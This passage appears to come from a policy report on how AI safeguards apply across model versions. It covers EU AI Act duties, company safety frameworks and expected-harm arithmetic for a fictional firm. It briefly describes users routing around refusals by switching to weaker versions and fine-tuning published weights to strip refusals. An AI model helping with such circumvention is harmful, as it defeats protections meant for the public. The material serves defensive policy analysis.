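Publishing a model's weights is also a poor way to satisfy users who object to its retirement. One thread on OpenAI's forum is a request that the company release the weights of Sora 2, its video model, before shutting it down. Users would keep the model, but OpenAI could no longer add safeguards to every copy. Developers deciding whether to publish should therefore consider how people might use the model years later, with better tools and without its original protections.

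### What European rules and company frameworks require

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission has published guidelines on what counts as a model.

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. It includes any later development by the same company, such as fine-tuning after release, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The duties continue through changes made after release (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). A company can't avoid these duties by calling an update a new version, and releasing a successor doesn't end them for a model that is still on sale.

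The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that PPC Land also describes. Small models may fall below it, so a company could follow the whole chapter for its largest model while its smallest, which may refuse harmful requests far less reliably, isn't covered.

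The Code requires a report on the risks and safeguards of each model it covers. The company has to update the report if the reasons for considering the model safe no longer hold, for example because it has given the model new tools. It also has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Once an old version is no longer among those models, its report is updated only when something triggers an update. A newly discovered bypass might trigger one, but only if the company is still looking for bypasses of that version.

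The Code also reduces the work for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Companies may not have to publish summaries for these models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says companies can also skip independent external evaluation, and that the safety comparison relies partly on benchmark results. This avoids repeating work when two versions are almost identical. But a compressed copy can match the original on ability tests and still answer requests that the original refused, so a company that uses this exception should compare harm rates too.

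The rules are much lighter for people who modify someone else's model. They count as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model of a given size, computation grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text. If the original learned from 15 trillion word fragments and someone fine-tunes it on 10 million, the fine-tuning uses about 1/1,500,000 of the original computation. Someone who weakens a published model's refusals will therefore almost never reach the threshold, though other laws may still apply to how they use the model.

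Companies also assess risk mainly one model at a time under their safety frameworks. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template for frameworks that follow the Code, with sections on reports for each model and on similarly safe models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, which it released the same day. Customers could choose between the two until Anthropic retired both in June 2026. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule likewise covers a list of named models, and OpenAI rates the risk of individual models.

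Some protections, such as bans on abusive accounts, extend across a company's services. But a reviewer who approves each model separately can miss downgrades, in which someone refused by one version turns to another. To catch these, the reviewer also has to consider what that person could get from the other versions.

### Equal protection or protection matched to ability

One argument for giving every version the same minimum protection is that attackers can choose the weakest one. A shared minimum is also easier to run. Fernhill could put one text classifier in its gateway, which would protect every new endpoint behind it from the first day, even if the endpoint's owner forgot to request protection.

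But using identical safeguards on every model can be wasteful. Suppose a classifier costs $1 per 1,000 requests, while serving those requests costs $10 on Large 3 and 50 cents on Small 3. The classifier adds 10% to the cost of Large 3 and triples the cost of Small 3. If it screens only for expert help with biological weapons, and Small 3 can't give any, customers pay three times as much for almost no protection, and some of their harmless requests are wrongly flagged.

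Matching safeguards to a model's ability avoids that waste. But it goes wrong when a company judges a weaker version only by its most advanced skills and then relaxes every safeguard on it, including those against fraud and harassment, where the model's ability makes little difference to the harm.

A better minimum limits expected harm (the harm rate times the damage per harmful answer) instead of requiring the same safeguards for every version. Suppose a harmful answer about hacking from Large 3 does ten times as much damage as one from Small 3. Large 3 has a harm rate of 2%, so Small 3 could have a rate of up to 20% without exceeding Large 3's expected harm. Small 3's actual rate is 12%, so it would pass. For harassment, a harmful answer from either model does the same damage, so Small 3's limit would be 2%, and it would fail by a wide margin. Fernhill could then give Small 3 a classifier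 for harassment and omit the expensive one for advanced hacking.

The damage is hard to estimate, and a company has an incentive to guess low for a version it would rather not spend money on. The harm rate comes from a test, but the tenfold difference in this example is a judgement. Without good evidence that the older model's help is less dangerous, the company should assume it is equally dangerous and apply the stricter limit.

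The estimate also becomes outdated. An old model that could only describe an attack may be able to carry one out after developers connect it to a code editor, a web browser and a team of other agents, even though its weights haven't changed. Fernhill should repeat the estimate whenever it gives an old version new tools, and retire the version if it can't afford the safeguards now needed.
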